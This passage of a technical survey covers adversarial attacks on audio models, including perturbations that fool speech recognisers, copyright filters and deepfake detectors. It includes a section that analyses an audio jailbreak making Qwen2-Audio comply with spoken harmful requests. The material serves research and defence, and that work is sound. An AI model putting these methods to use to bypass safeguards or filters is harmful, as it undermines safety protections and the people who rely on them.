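3. Lower τ and carry on from the perturbation already found.
4. When no perturbation within the limit works any more, keep the last one that did.

They took the first 100 test clips of Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection of recorded sentences, and picked ten wrong transcripts at random for each clip. The attack succeeded for every pair. The mean distortion was −31 decibels, as mentioned earlier, with a 95% interval from −15 to −45. Some examples were rather noisy, since at −15 decibels the perturbation's peak is 18% of the speech's. Each extra letter in the target added about 0.1 decibels of distortion, while longer recordings were easier to alter. One example took about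 an hour on a single graphics card, or a few minutes when they computed ten at once.

The CTC loss makes these perturbations louder than they need to be. In the three-frame example, greedy decoding already gives "at", yet the loss is still 0.56, so an optimiser would go on strengthening letters that have already won. If DeepSpeech writes ABCX and the target is ABCD, the attacker only needs to change the last letter, but the CTC loss also rewards a more A-like A. Carlini and Wagner's improved method scores each frame separately and stops as soon as the wanted symbol leads:

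ℓ(y, s) = max( largest y_r with r ≠ s, minus y_s ; 0 )

Here y holds the scores for one frame and s is the symbol the attacker wants. The formula in their paper has the two scores swapped, which would penalise the attacker for succeeding. The form above fits their explanation, and it is their earlier penalty for images with the margin κ set to zero.

A loss for each frame requires a known alignment. They got one by running the CTC attack first and taking the most probable symbol in every frame of its result. With that alignment fixed, they started again from the perturbation they had and made it quieter, using a separate weight for each frame because some letters are harder to force than others. The mean distortion fell to −38 decibels, less than half the earlier amplitude. However, the attack is guaranteed to work only under greedy decoding. Under beam search, the transcripts were often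 closer to the target than to the original sentence but didn't match the target exactly.

| What the attack does to the recording | Distortion | Peak of the perturbation relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Speech becomes a chosen sentence, CTC loss | −31 dB on average | 2.8% |
| Speech becomes a chosen sentence, fixed alignment, greedy decoding only | −38 dB on average | 1.3% |
| Speech becomes silence | below −45 dB | under 0.6% |
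| Classical music becomes a chosen sentence | −20 dB on average | 10% |
| Speech becomes text at 50 characters a second | −18 dB on average | 13% |

Hiding speech from a recogniser takes a much smaller change to the recording than making it transcribe words that were never spoken. This partly explains why long recordings are easier to attack, because the attacker can suppress the sounds that don't fit and keep a subsequence that nearly spells the target. Music has no speech sounds to keep, and the five-second music clips also needed up to four times as many optimisation steps as speech. DeepSpeech can be made to transcribe at most fifty characters a second, because it outputs only one symbol per frame.

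The fast gradient sign method could garble a transcript but couldn't produce a chosen one. The CTC loss dropped quickly at first along the method's single direction, then levelled off long before the target appeared. Carlini and Wagner took this as preliminary evidence that the linear explanation of adversarial examples doesn't apply to audio. Their evidence comes from one recogniser, whose recurrent layers pass a state from frame to frame and so make the loss highly nonlinear. They were also trying to force a chosen sentence, which is harder than causing the wrong labels that the linear explanation was meant to explain.

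Carlini and Wagner's perturbations stopped working when played aloud, though *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) reports exact matches in 40% of playbacks in one setting.

### One perturbation for any speech

An attack on live speech needs a universal perturbation, a single alteration that works across different recordings. Carlini and Wagner left open whether one exists for speech recognisers. Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, found that one does, provided the attacker only needs the transcript to be badly wrong and doesn't need to choose its wording.

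They defined "badly wrong" as a character error rate above 0.5 and counted a recording that reached this as a success. The character error rate is the number of letters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one transcript into the other, divided by the length of the original.

Their algorithm builds the perturbation v by the usual universal procedure, but computes each small correction differently. For images, each correction pushes the input just across the nearest boundary between two labels. A recogniser has such boundaries in every frame, so Neekhara and colleagues instead searched for a correction r that minimises

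c · ‖r‖₂² − L(x + v + r, y)

where L is the CTC loss and y is the transcript before the attack. Hossen and Hei later used the same trade-off between error and loudness. The perturbation was 150,000 samples long, about nine seconds, and they cut it or padded it with zeros to fit each recording.

They built the perturbation from 5,000 Common Voice clips and tested it on other clips. It succeeded on 89.06% of them when each sample could change by up to 300 units out of 32,768, with a mean distortion of about −32 decibels. Carlini and Wagner's tailor-made perturbations were roughly as loud, but they made the recogniser write a chosen sentence. Lowering the limit to 100 units reduced the success rate to 56.13%. The 300-unit perturbation also succeeded on 42.05% of clips with a recogniser based on WaveNet, a different architecture that wasn't used to build it.

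Later work extended the method. *DUAP* (2026) credits Zong and colleagues with universal perturbations that force a specific transcript. According to *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025), a universal perturbation must still be so large that it spoils the sound.

The universal approach did less damage to a newer recogniser, wav2vec 2.0, which works on the raw waveform and also uses CTC. *Hearing the Unspoken* tested a universal perturbation on it at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels. The word error rate, which is the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced divided by the length of the correct transcript, rose from 2% to an average of 13.8% when the attack began immediately after the opening seconds of speech. The perturbation covered only three seconds of each recording, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Neekhara and colleagues' 89%.

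The main attack in *Hearing the Unspoken* transcribes the first seconds of speech, uses a language model to predict the next words, and generates a perturbation to fit them. In the best setting, the word error rate reached 35.6%, compared with 15.2% for the same generator without text. That setting assumes no delay between listening and attacking, although the whole process takes 0.6 seconds on average. With a delay of half a second or a second, the error rate was between 11% and 21%, and in one of those settings the generator caused more errors without text.

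It is also unclear why the text helps. Replacing the prediction with the recogniser's own transcript of the attacked words weakened the attack in most settings, though one would expect the opposite if foreknowledge were the reason. A gradient attack with access to the full recording also did worse, at 17.0% against 35.6%. Such an attack should mark the upper limit, so its lower score probably has more to do with how thoroughly it was run than with the value of prediction.

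The same perturbations raised the error rate of HuBERT, another CTC recogniser, to as much as 19%, but Whisper-small's error rate stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of its usual 4%. *Hearing the Unspoken* offers three reasons: Whisper uses a mel spectrogram instead of the raw waveform, it was trained on 680,000 hours of transcribed speech, and its decoder can use the surrounding words to correct a damaged sound.

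### Recognisers that write token by token

Whisper doesn't choose a symbol for every frame. Its decoder writes one token at a time and computes the probabilities for the next token from the whole recording and the tokens already written. For a target of M tokens the loss is

L(x, t) = −Σ log P(t_m | x, t₁ … t_{m−1}), summed over m from 1 to M

The attacker no longer has to add up alignments, because nothing ties a token to a particular frame, but each token now depends on the ones before it. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, found that the standard Carlini-Wagner attack worked poorly on Whisper because the first token was especially hard to change. Counting that token's loss twice was enough to make the attack work. The first token is probably harder to change because it depends on the sound alone, while the plausible choices for later tokens are limited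 by the words already written.

The experiments covered nine Whisper models and, for comparison, a SpeechBrain model of similar design trained on far less speech. The recordings came from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. The untargeted attack used projected gradient descent on 75 clips. The targeted attack tried to get 17 clips transcribed as the same fixed sentence.

| Model | Word error rate, no attack | With white noise as strong as the speech | Untargeted attack at 40 dB | Targeted success rate | Average signal-to-noise ratio, targeted |
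|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% | 100% | 37 dB |
| Whisper tiny, English only | 3.4% | 89.6% | 87.8% | 94.1% | 41.3 dB |
| Whisper medium, English only | 1.7% | 40.3% | 39.3% | 76.5% | 40.5 dB |
| Whisper tiny | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 82.3% | 36.6 dB |
| Whisper small | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 52.9% | 32.0 dB |
| Whisper large | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 82.4% | 26.6 dB |

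At 40 decibels the perturbation has one ten-thousandth of the power of the speech, yet it harmed Whisper large about as much as white noise with the same power as the speech. The SpeechBrain and Whisper small rows show that Whisper small's extra training data helped it cope much better with white noise, but the two models were almost equally vulnerable to the attack. Larger Whisper models resisted the untargeted attack better than smaller ones.

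The targeted results are less reliable. They come from 17 clips, so the gap between 52.9% and 82.4% is only five recordings. Olivier and Raj also say they counted a success only above 30 decibels, but the average for Whisper large is 26.6 decibels, so the reported rates can't all follow that rule.

Multilingual Whisper models can also be attacked through language identification. Before transcribing, they classify the recording as one language, and the decoder then writes with that label as its starting point. Olivier and Raj attacked only this step in the medium model, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 45 decibels. For Armenian and Lithuanian, which are rare in Whisper's training data, the word error rate rose above 100%, and the output was mostly nonsense mixing the true language with the false one. The rate can exceed 100% because added words count as errors. In one example from *Speech Tokenizers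 are Vulnerable* (2026), an attack made Whisper Large replace a ten-word sentence with looping text that scored 250%. For English and Italian, the language attack added between 16 and 60 percentage points to the word error rate, except when the target language was the true one. A universal version, built from only 70 sentences, added 20 to 40 points across the languages tested.

### A sound that ends the transcript

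The decoder stops when it writes a special end-of-text token. If that token comes first, the transcript is empty, however much speech follows. Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, looked for a short sound a that causes this when placed before any recording x. They adjusted its samples to maximise

Σ log P(first token = end of text | a followed by xⱼ), summed over the training recordings xⱼ

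with no sample above 2% of the largest possible value. The sound lasts 0.64 seconds, or 10,240 samples. Unlike a perturbation laid over speech, it doesn't have to match the speech in length or timing, and the speech itself stays untouched. It probably sounds like a burst of faint static. Raina and colleagues judged its loudness from spectrograms, and because it comes before the speech, the speaker's voice doesn't cover it.

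A separate sound was trained for each of eight Whisper models, from tiny to medium, and tested on LibriSpeech recordings not used in training. Between 97.8% and 99.7% of the transcripts came out empty. A random sound of the same length had no effect. On recordings of talks, television broadcasts and volunteers reading sentences aloud, between 92.4% and 100% of the transcripts were empty.

The attack failed mostly on long recordings. With the medium model, the recordings that still produced text averaged 25 words under attack, down from 43 without it. Those that produced no text would normally have averaged 17 words. The attack was also less effective when Whisper translated speech into English instead of transcribing it. The tiny model still produced nothing for at least 94.2% of recordings in each of four languages, but the share for the medium model ranged from 10.5% for French to 50.7%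 for German.

A sound trained on the tiny model never silenced the base, small or medium model, and one trained on the medium model never silenced the smaller ones. Raina and colleagues explain this by how the models represent tokens internally. Ordinary words have similar neighbours in every model; for example, "boy" is close to "boys" and usually to "girl". The end-of-text token corresponds to no real sound, so its neighbours differ from model to model, and each model needs its own artificial trigger. Training on several models at once helped only in part. One such sound silenced both the tiny and base English-only models on more than 98% of recordings but had no effect on the small model, which was also used in training.

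*Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) found that the trigger could be made less noticeable on the English-only tiny and small models. A sound with a quarter of the permitted amplitude still emptied 80.4% of transcripts on the tiny model and 94.8% on the small one, and about 0.4 seconds seemed to be long enough. The paper also tested a looser goal, which allowed the end-of-text token anywhere among the first few tokens. This raised the success rate to 97.9% on the tiny model but lowered it to 22.5% on the small one, where the training hadn't converged. Most of these figures come from single runs.

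In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the muting attack on Whisper-small and on versions of it retrained on attacked recordings. The word error rate was 99.52% on the original model but only about 6% on the retrained versions, hardly more than with no attack. However, they built the sound on the original model and never adapted it to the retrained ones. Such sounds don't carry over between Whisper models, so some of the improvement may simply come from the changed weights, and an attacker who has the new weights could train a new sound. Liao and colleagues' own attack, which alters an internal representation of the speech and then regenerates the audio, kept the error rate between 67% and 71% on the same retrained models, also without being adapted to them.

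To make a CTC recogniser write a particular text, an attacker has to steer its output symbols throughout the recording. A token-by-token recogniser is harder to mislead through local damage to the sound, but a few early decisions, such as the language, the task and when to end the transcript, affect everything after them. According to *GhostPrefix* (2026), a sound of less than a second can override the instruction that tells Whisper which task to perform. The paper itself uses a similar prefix to attack recognisers that transcribe speech as it arrives, and covers several types of decoder.

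An attacker can also delay the end-of-text token instead of bringing it forward, so that the decoder keeps writing. SlothSpeech does this with small changes to the waveform, and made transcription take up to 40 times as long. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes it as the first attack of this kind on speech recognition. *Never Stop Speaking* (2026) applied the same idea to two language models that take speech as input. The attack succeeded in 87% and 84% of attempts, with outputs more than four times their normal length.

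## What changes when the attack works on the spectrogram?

An image network can learn to classify sounds from pictures of their spectrograms. In *A Robust Approach for Securing Audio Classification Against Adversarial Attacks*, Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2019) trained two image networks, AlexNet and GoogLeNet, on spectrograms of everyday sounds such as sirens, dog barks and rain. Standard image attacks, including the fast gradient sign method and a Carlini-Wagner attack, misled both networks on more than 90% of the altered spectrograms.

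Esmaeilpour and colleagues did not convert their adversarial examples from spectrograms back into audio, so nobody heard them. Some of the images were the sum of three different tables computed from one recording, with values capped at 1, and there is no standard way to turn such a sum back into sound. An attacker who uploads a file or plays a recording needs audio, so they would have to do this conversion.

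### Most altered spectrograms belong to no sound

Suppose software cuts one second of speech (16,000 samples) into frames of 512 samples, starting a new frame every 128 samples. Ignoring the edges, this gives 125 frames. The Fourier transform of each frame has 257 frequencies, each with a magnitude and a phase. The values at the lowest and highest frequencies are real, so they take one number each instead of two, and a frame comes to 512 numbers, as many as it has samples.

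| Representation | Numbers per second |
|---|---|
| Waveform | 16,000 |
| Complex transform, with phases | 125 × 512 = 64,000 |
| Magnitudes only | 125 × 257 = 32,125 |
| Mel spectrogram with 80 bands | 125 × 80 = 10,000 |

The complex transform holds four times as many numbers as the waveform because each sample falls into four frames, and the four copies have to agree. *Consistent ICA* (2020) explains that the transforms of real recordings fill only a subspace with as many dimensions as the recording has samples. Here the subspace has 16,000 dimensions out of 64,000, so an attacker who changes entries freely will almost always produce a transform outside it.

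An attacker can easily draw a spectrogram with one bright column between dark ones, but no audio can produce a burst of noise in one frame with complete silence in the frames before and after. Every sample in the middle frame also lies in one of its two neighbours. If both neighbours are silent, all those samples are zero, so the middle frame must be silent too.

*DiffPhase* (2022) gives the usual test. A complex spectrogram C is consistent, meaning that it belongs to a sound, if it survives a round trip:

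C = STFT(iSTFT(C))

The short-time Fourier transform (STFT) covers the framing, the window and the Fourier transform, and iSTFT is its inverse. The inverse always returns some waveform, even for an inconsistent table. *Time-Frequency Phase Retrieval for Audio* (2021) explains that the inverse first projects such a table onto the consistent ones, so the new sound has a different spectrogram from the one the attacker made. In the example, if the projection is orthogonal, a random change to the 64,000 numbers keeps only a quarter of its energy on average. An optimised change may lose more or less, and the lost part may be what misled the network.

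Most networks receive only magnitudes, so the attacker must also supply phases to turn the altered spectrogram back into audio. The original recording's phases work well if the magnitudes have changed little. Without them, the attacker can use the Griffin-Lim algorithm, which alternates between imposing the wanted magnitudes and projecting onto the set of spectrograms that a real signal can produce. According to *From Spikes to Speech* (2025), this works because neighbouring frames share samples and so restrict each other's phases. *Deep Griffin-Lim Iteration* (2019) notes that the algorithm often needs many rounds and still gives poor sound.

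For mel spectrograms, the counting argument no longer rules out most altered tables, but pooling frequencies into bands removes detail that the attacker must restore. The method in *Signal Reconstruction from Mel-spectrogram Based on Bi-level Consistency* (2023) therefore estimates the magnitudes of all the original frequencies as well as the phases. In *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2019) rebuilt unaltered music from mel spectrograms with Griffin-Lim and measured an average signal-to-noise ratio of 8.7 decibels. That measure also penalises inaudible phase errors, but the researchers described the result as very noisy.

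*From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models* (2022) calls spectrogram and signal "bijectively convertible", meaning that each determines the other. This is true of the complex transform of an existing recording, but not of magnitudes, mel bands, or a spectrogram that an attack has altered.

### Three routes, and who can take them

| Route | What the attacker must be able to do | Where it fits |
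|---|---|---|
| Perturb the spectrogram, then rebuild the audio | Compute gradients for the spectrogram, on the target or on a stand-in, and supply a file | Uploads to a classifier or filter |
| Optimise the waveform through the transform | Compute gradients through the transform as well, and supply a file | Uploads, and a starting point for attacks through the air |
| Perturb only the spectrogram | Change numbers inside the system, between the transform and the network | Compromised software, or developers who test and train their own model |

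Changing only the spectrogram makes sense for developers, who can feed any input to their own network. *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (2026) trains a synthetic speech detector on mel spectrograms perturbed only at high frequencies, so that the detector relies less on fragile cues there. An earlier method, F-SAT, perturbs the magnitudes and then rebuilds the waveform, which takes extra computation. The newer method skips the rebuilding. However, the results of such attacks are only an upper estimate of what outsiders can do.

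Kereliuk and colleagues had dealt with the rebuilding problem in 2015, in their attack on music classifiers. They put the round trip inside the attack:

1. Move the magnitudes along the gradient towards the chosen genre, and set any negative ones to zero.
2. Attach the phases of the original recording and compute a waveform.
3. Transform this waveform again and keep its magnitudes, which now belong to a real sound.
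4. Pull the result back towards the original if it exceeds the limit on the signal-to-noise ratio.
5. Repeat until the network is confident enough in the chosen genre.

Kereliuk and colleagues attacked two networks that were each 63% accurate on a collection of Latin music, lifting the limit on the perturbation's loudness and aiming for any wrong answer. The accuracy of a network that classifies single frames fell to 3%, with an average signal-to-noise ratio of 37.8 decibels. The accuracy of a convolutional network that processes 2.35 seconds at once fell only to 21%, even though the perturbation was louder, with a ratio of 9.6 decibels, or about a third of the music's amplitude. The changes were audible, but melody, rhythm, lyrics and instruments stayed the same.

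Koerich and colleagues reconstructed the audio only once, after the attack. An iterated version of the fast gradient sign method cut the accuracy of their spectrogram network, which classifies music into ten genres, from 75.8% to 11.6%. They then combined the altered magnitudes with the original phases and gave the resulting audio to a different network, which takes waveforms. The second network's accuracy fell from 78.0% to 33.4%, and to 27.9% with the single-step version of the attack.

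The attack still worked after the conversion, but it is hard to say how well. The single-step perturbation was weaker against the spectrogram network but stronger against the waveform network, and it was louder, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 14.6 decibels compared with 20.2. Ordinary noise of the same strength might account for some of the drop in accuracy, but Koerich and colleagues did not test it. They also did not report whether the rebuilt audio still misled the spectrogram network. Their abstract leads with a fall in accuracy from 81.9% to 12.1%, but that result is for mel spectrograms, which they did not test as audio because even the unaltered ones sounded too noisy after rebuilding.

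Optimising the waveform avoids this difficulty because every candidate is already a recording. Koerich and colleagues worked on the spectrogram instead because, they argued, waveforms are long and therefore slow to optimise. But only their mel spectrogram, with 27,584 entries, is shorter than the waveform. Five seconds of music at 22,050 samples a second make 110,250 samples, and their magnitude spectrogram has 431 × 257 = 110,767 entries.

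### Copyright filters

A copyright filter computes a fingerprint of each upload and checks it against a library of protected works. Saadatpanah, Shafahi and Goldstein (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Copyright Detection Systems*, gave three reasons to expect such filters to be vulnerable. First, the attacker uploads a file directly, so the perturbation doesn't have to survive being recorded by a microphone. Second, most uploads match nothing in the library, so the filter has to set a high bar for declaring a match. Third, protected and unprotected works may have very similar features, so a small change can be enough to make the filter mistake one for the other.

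They had no access to commercial filters, so they built a stand-in based on the published method of Shazam, the app that identifies songs. Its fingerprint is a map of the peaks in the spectrogram. Let φ(x) be the magnitudes and ψ(x) a table with a 1 at each peak and 0 elsewhere. An attacker can then lower

J = Σ φ(x + δ) · ψ(x + δ) · ψ(x), summed over all cells of the spectrogram

which counts the peaks that altered and original music share, weighted by their strength. All the steps up to the peaks are ordinary network layers, so projected gradient descent can follow the loss back to the waveform. With samples scaled to run from 0 to 1, a largest change of 0.012 removed 90% of the peaks and 0.038 removed 99%.

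This loss transfers poorly to other systems because moving a peak by one cell is enough to satisfy it, and another system may tolerate that shift. Saadatpanah and colleagues therefore used a loss that pushes each peak out of its whole neighbourhood. They tested 30 seconds from each of two well-known songs.

| Service, 2019 | Largest change that evaded it | Random noise needed for the same effect |
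|---|---|---|
| AudioTag | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| YouTube Content ID | 0.10 | 0.32 |

The perturbation was hard to notice in the AudioTag test but quite noticeable in the YouTube test, although listeners would still recognise the songs at once. The tests used two songs and the services as they were that year, so they are a proof of concept and provide little evidence about the filters of 2026.

The most recent test, in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026), covers open fingerprinting methods. Its gradient attack on CLAP, a neural network that turns a sound into a vector describing its content, evaded CLAP on all 60 tracks, even at a median signal-to-noise ratio of 43 decibels. Chromaprint recognised all of the same files at every attack strength. Two other fingerprints, the ISCC Audio-Code and audfprint, missed 27% and 12% of the tracks at the loudest setting,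 where the perturbation acts like plain noise. A small pitch shift, which needs no gradients, evaded all three fingerprints.

Saadatpanah and colleagues suspected that their 2019 attack transferred because AudioTag's design resembled their stand-in. A perturbation that moves peaks should also harm any system that relies on them. An attack on CLAP need not move peaks, which may explain why this one did not transfer. Some researchers have stopped using added noise. *MAIA* (2025), for example, finds the passages that matter most to a genre classifier or a cover-song detector and regenerates them in altered form.

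### Detectors of synthetic speech

Deepfake detectors classify a voice as real or synthetic, and take either the waveform or a spectrogram as input. *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) tests both kinds of detector with gradient attacks and with simple changes such as pitch shifting. It finds that each input has advantages and suggests combining them. *SHIELD* (2025) describes earlier attacks that used a generative network to produce the perturbation and reduced the accuracy of advanced detectors to nearly zero.

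*Escaping the Linearity Trap* (2026) attacks detectors of synthetic singing. It builds the attack on other models and fixes all settings before trying it on the targets, which is a sound protocol. As part of its evidence that the change is hard to notice, it shows two mel spectrograms that look alike. This is weak evidence because a mel spectrogram leaves out phase and fine detail that a listener may hear.

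Ordinary audio processing can also fool detectors, without anyone computing gradients. In *Proteus*, Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed (2026) searched for chains of everyday processing, such as compression, reverberation and simulated internet calls, that fool the production detector at their own company, Resemble AI. Some chains reliably changed its classification while keeping the speech intelligible and the speaker recognisable. In *Robust Workflow Generation via Adversarial Learning for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), an automated adversary learned to favour compression, quantisation and changes of pitch or tempo, and gave little weight to random noise.

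A watermark meant to protect recordings can cause deepfake detectors to make errors. Yong, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Audio Watermarking*, added an inaudible watermark at a signal-to-noise ratio of about 39 decibels and ran seven detectors. The paper reports the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a detector accepts fakes at the same rate as it rejects real voices. On one test collection from 2021, it rose from 2–11% to about 30%. On a collection of deepfakes from the internet, it rose only from 7–8% to 8–9% for the best three detectors.

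Yong and colleagues suggest that clean, uniform test data encourage detectors to rely on fragile cues. The way the watermark interacts with the 2021 collection may also be a cause, since all seven detectors ended between 29.3% and 30.8% on it despite their different designs and starting points.

### Where in the sound does a jailbreak sit?

If one frequency band carried an attack, a defender could watch or filter that band. In *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen2-Audio, an openly available audio-language model. They used AdvWave-P, a published attack that adds a perturbation to a spoken harmful request. Across 520 requests, a language model judged that Qwen2-Audio complied with 0.8% of the plain recordings and 76.7% of the attacked ones.

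For each attacked recording, they computed the transform of the perturbation alone, set one band to zero, rebuilt the waveform and asked the model again. With eight bands spaced along the mel scale, removing the highest cut the attack success rate to 5.4%, which looks like a clear location. But the ranking of the bands followed almost exactly from how much of the perturbation's energy each contained, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Other ways of cutting changed the picture:

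| What they removed from the perturbation | Attack success rate afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.7% |
| Highest of eight mel-spaced bands | 5.4% |
| Lowest of eight mel-spaced bands | 24% |
| Any one of eight bands with equal energy | 7–16% |
| Any one of eight bands of equal width in hertz | 30% or less |
| A random continuous half of the mel-spaced range (50 requests) | 1.5% |
| As much energy as one band holds, by turning down the whole perturbation | 75–79% |

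A second model evaluated the equal-energy, equal-width and volume tests, so small differences between rows mean little. The volume test is also milder than it seems, because turning a perturbation down changes it far less than removing part of it. A fairer control removed the same energy and the same number of cells as a continuous band, but scattered the cells over the spectrogram. Removing the band weakened the attack more than this control did at low frequencies, while at high frequencies both nearly stopped it.

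The perturbation thus depends on many frequencies at once. In a trial with 20 requests, Chen and colleagues built new perturbations confined to one or two bands, which succeeded in 0%, 25% and 40% of attempts. Perturbations confined to a random half of the cells succeeded 86% of the time on average. When they used sixteen bands of equal energy, removing the narrow band from 7,520 to 7,960 hertz reduced the success rate to 10%. They ran no matched control at that resolution, so it is unclear whether that band is especially important.

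They also measured how far removing a band shifted the internal vectors for the audio at each of the language model's 32 layers, and whether larger shifts went with failed jailbreaks. After adjusting for the request and the band's energy, they found this link at every layer. Its coefficient grew from 0.63 where the audio enters the language model to 0.93 at layer 30 (95% interval for the increase, 0.11 to 0.51).

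This is a correlation, so it does not show that the jailbreak occurs in the late layers. When Chen and colleagues copied vectors from the attacked run into a run on the clean recording, the jailbreak returned only if they copied them into layers near the input. That test covered 12 requests and could not detect effects that build up over several layers.

The results apply to one attack on one model. LLaMA-Omni, the other model tested, already complied with 41% of the plain recordings, which left too little room to measure the effect of single bands. The success rates also depend on the judge. On a subset of 50 requests, the main judge classified 76% of the attacks as successful, while a newer model classified 64% as successful. The experiment removed frequencies only from the perturbation, so it does not test a filter, which would have to remove them from the speech as well.

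## Can people hear the change, and does it survive a loudspeaker and a room?

Whether people notice a perturbation depends on its loudness and on what else they hear at that moment. Hiss that is obvious in a pause can be inaudible under a loud vowel, and an attacker can use this to hide a perturbation in a file. The attack is harder when the file is played through a loudspeaker, because the equipment and the room alter the perturbation before it reaches the model.

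### How one sound hides another

A loud tone makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called auditory masking. The tone also hides quiet sounds shortly after it and, for a much shorter time, just before it. MP3 compression uses masking thresholds, the levels below which sounds are hidden, to leave out parts of a recording. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, used the same thresholds to find where an attacker can hide added sound. *Disappeared Command* (2022) describes attacks that use masking in time as well as frequency.

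In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) based a penalty on frequency masking. They computed a threshold θ(k, u) for each frequency k and frame u of the original recording.

1. Measure the level of every frequency in the frame, in decibels.
2. Pick out the peaks that a person could hear in silence and that are the loudest in their neighbourhood.
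3. Raise the threshold around each peak, by less and less further away from it.
4. Combine these raised thresholds with the faintest level a person can hear in silence.

If P(k, u) is the level of the perturbation in the same cell, then

masking penalty = average of max(P(k, u) − θ(k, u), 0) over all cells

Suppose three cells have thresholds of 50, 50 and 20 decibels, and the perturbation reaches 48, 53 and 18. Only the second cell exceeds its threshold, by 3 decibels, so the average penalty over the three cells is 1. In a Euclidean norm, the first cell would contribute a thousand times as much energy as the third, although a listener should hear neither.

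The attack minimises

L(x + δ, t) + α · masking penalty

Qin and colleagues found this hard from scratch, because a large perturbation starts too far above the threshold. They first limited the perturbation's peak, as Carlini and Wagner had done. Once the attack worked, they dropped that limit and reduced the penalty. They raised the penalty's weight, α, when the attack was succeeding and lowered it when the attack kept failing.

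The threshold comes from a model of hearing and depends on that model's assumptions. Qin and colleagues set the loudest part of the original to 96 decibels, but a listener who turns up the volume may hear parts of the perturbation in quiet passages that were assumed to be inaudible. Their frames are 2,048 samples long, or 128 milliseconds at 16,000 samples a second. A frame can include both a loud vowel and the silence before it, and its threshold may then allow a perturbation in the silence, where the vowel hides very little.

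### What listeners noticed

Schönherr and colleagues attacked Kaldi, an open-source speech recogniser, by feeding it files directly. They multiplied the gradient in each cell by a factor that falls to zero as the perturbation reaches the threshold plus a tolerance λ. The table shows their results for speech after 500 steps. The word error rate compares Kaldi's transcript with the attacker's target, so a low value means a successful attack.

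| Tolerance λ | Word error rate against the target | Their measure of audible noise | Signal-to-noise ratio, successful examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No thresholds | 2.1% | 10.1 dB | 15.9 dB |
| 40 dB | 11.1% | 6.5 dB | 17.9 dB |
| 20 dB | 36.4% | 5.5 dB | 21.8 dB |
| 0 dB | 138.2% | 3.1 dB | 19.4 dB |

Tighter thresholds made the noise less audible and the attack less reliable. More computation improved reliability. With up to 5,000 steps and targets short enough for the recording, at least 91 of 100 attempts reached the exact target, even at λ = 0. Choosing the best timing for the target words made the attack more reliable and less audible. At λ = 20, it lowered the word error rate from 64.3% to 36.4% and the audible noise from 7.0 to 5.5 decibels.

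In one listening test, 22 people wore headphones in a soundproofed room and wrote down what they heard. Their word error rate was 12.59% on the original recordings and 12.61% on the altered ones. Nobody made out the hidden sentence, but listeners may still have heard that something was wrong with the altered recordings.

In a second test, 30 people rated the sound quality of altered speech, music and birdsong against the original, and the results of 27 counted. Altered versions made with hearing thresholds scored significantly better than those made without, but listeners usually rated the original higher still. The exception was one recording of birdsong, whose altered versions often scored about as well as the original.

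Qin and colleagues asked more directly whether people could hear the change. They recruited 80 people online, removed three who failed control questions, and gave each person one of three tasks. All the altered recordings fooled Lingvo, the speech recogniser the team attacked, when fed to it as files.

| Question | Carlini-Wagner attack | Masked attack | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this recording contain any noise? | 66% said yes | 23% said yes | 19% for untouched recordings |
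| Which of these two sounds more natural? | 82% chose the original | 66% chose the original | 50% by guessing |
| Are these two recordings identical? | 24% said yes | 76% said yes | 85% for the same file played twice |

The masked attack is imperceptible as measured by the first question, because the difference between 23% and 19% was not statistically significant. But people who could compare the two versions, as in the second question, often picked out the original. The first question is closer to a real attack, in which the victim has never heard the original, though the second matters if the attacker alters a well-known song.

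### When the number and the ear disagree

Signal-to-noise ratio counts all of a perturbation's energy, regardless of how audible it is, so a recording with a lower ratio can sound better than one with a higher ratio. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi, 2023) describes a test in which 25 of the researchers' colleagues and friends heard samples of four kinds of adversarial example made for a SpeechBrain recogniser. The attack with the second-lowest ratio sounded best to them.

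| Recording | Average signal-to-noise ratio | Listeners who called it clean | Average quality rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 82% | – |
| Carlini-Wagner attack | 22.7 dB | 14% | 2.58 |
| With masking | 7.1 dB | 36% | 1.18 |
| Built to survive rooms | 15.6 dB | 2% | 3.68 |
| With masking and built to survive rooms | 3.6 dB | 6% | 2.56 |

The masked perturbation had about 37 times the power of the Carlini-Wagner one, yet more than twice as many listeners called the recording clean. The abstract reports an improvement in signal-to-noise ratio, but by the usual definition the ratio fell.

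Schönherr and colleagues' results show a similar but smaller disagreement. λ = 20 was quieter than λ = 0 by signal-to-noise ratio, but λ = 0 did better on their own measure of audible noise. Listeners also rated λ = 0 slightly higher, though the difference was not significant.

Researchers still use the ratio because it is easy to compute and compare. Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, limit their attacks to 30 decibels but note that this does not guarantee inaudibility, so they also ran an attack shaped to human hearing under the same limit. The shaping made the attack less effective. On a model hardened against attacks, keyword-spotting accuracy was 79.5% under the shaped attack and 69.5% under a standard gradient attack.

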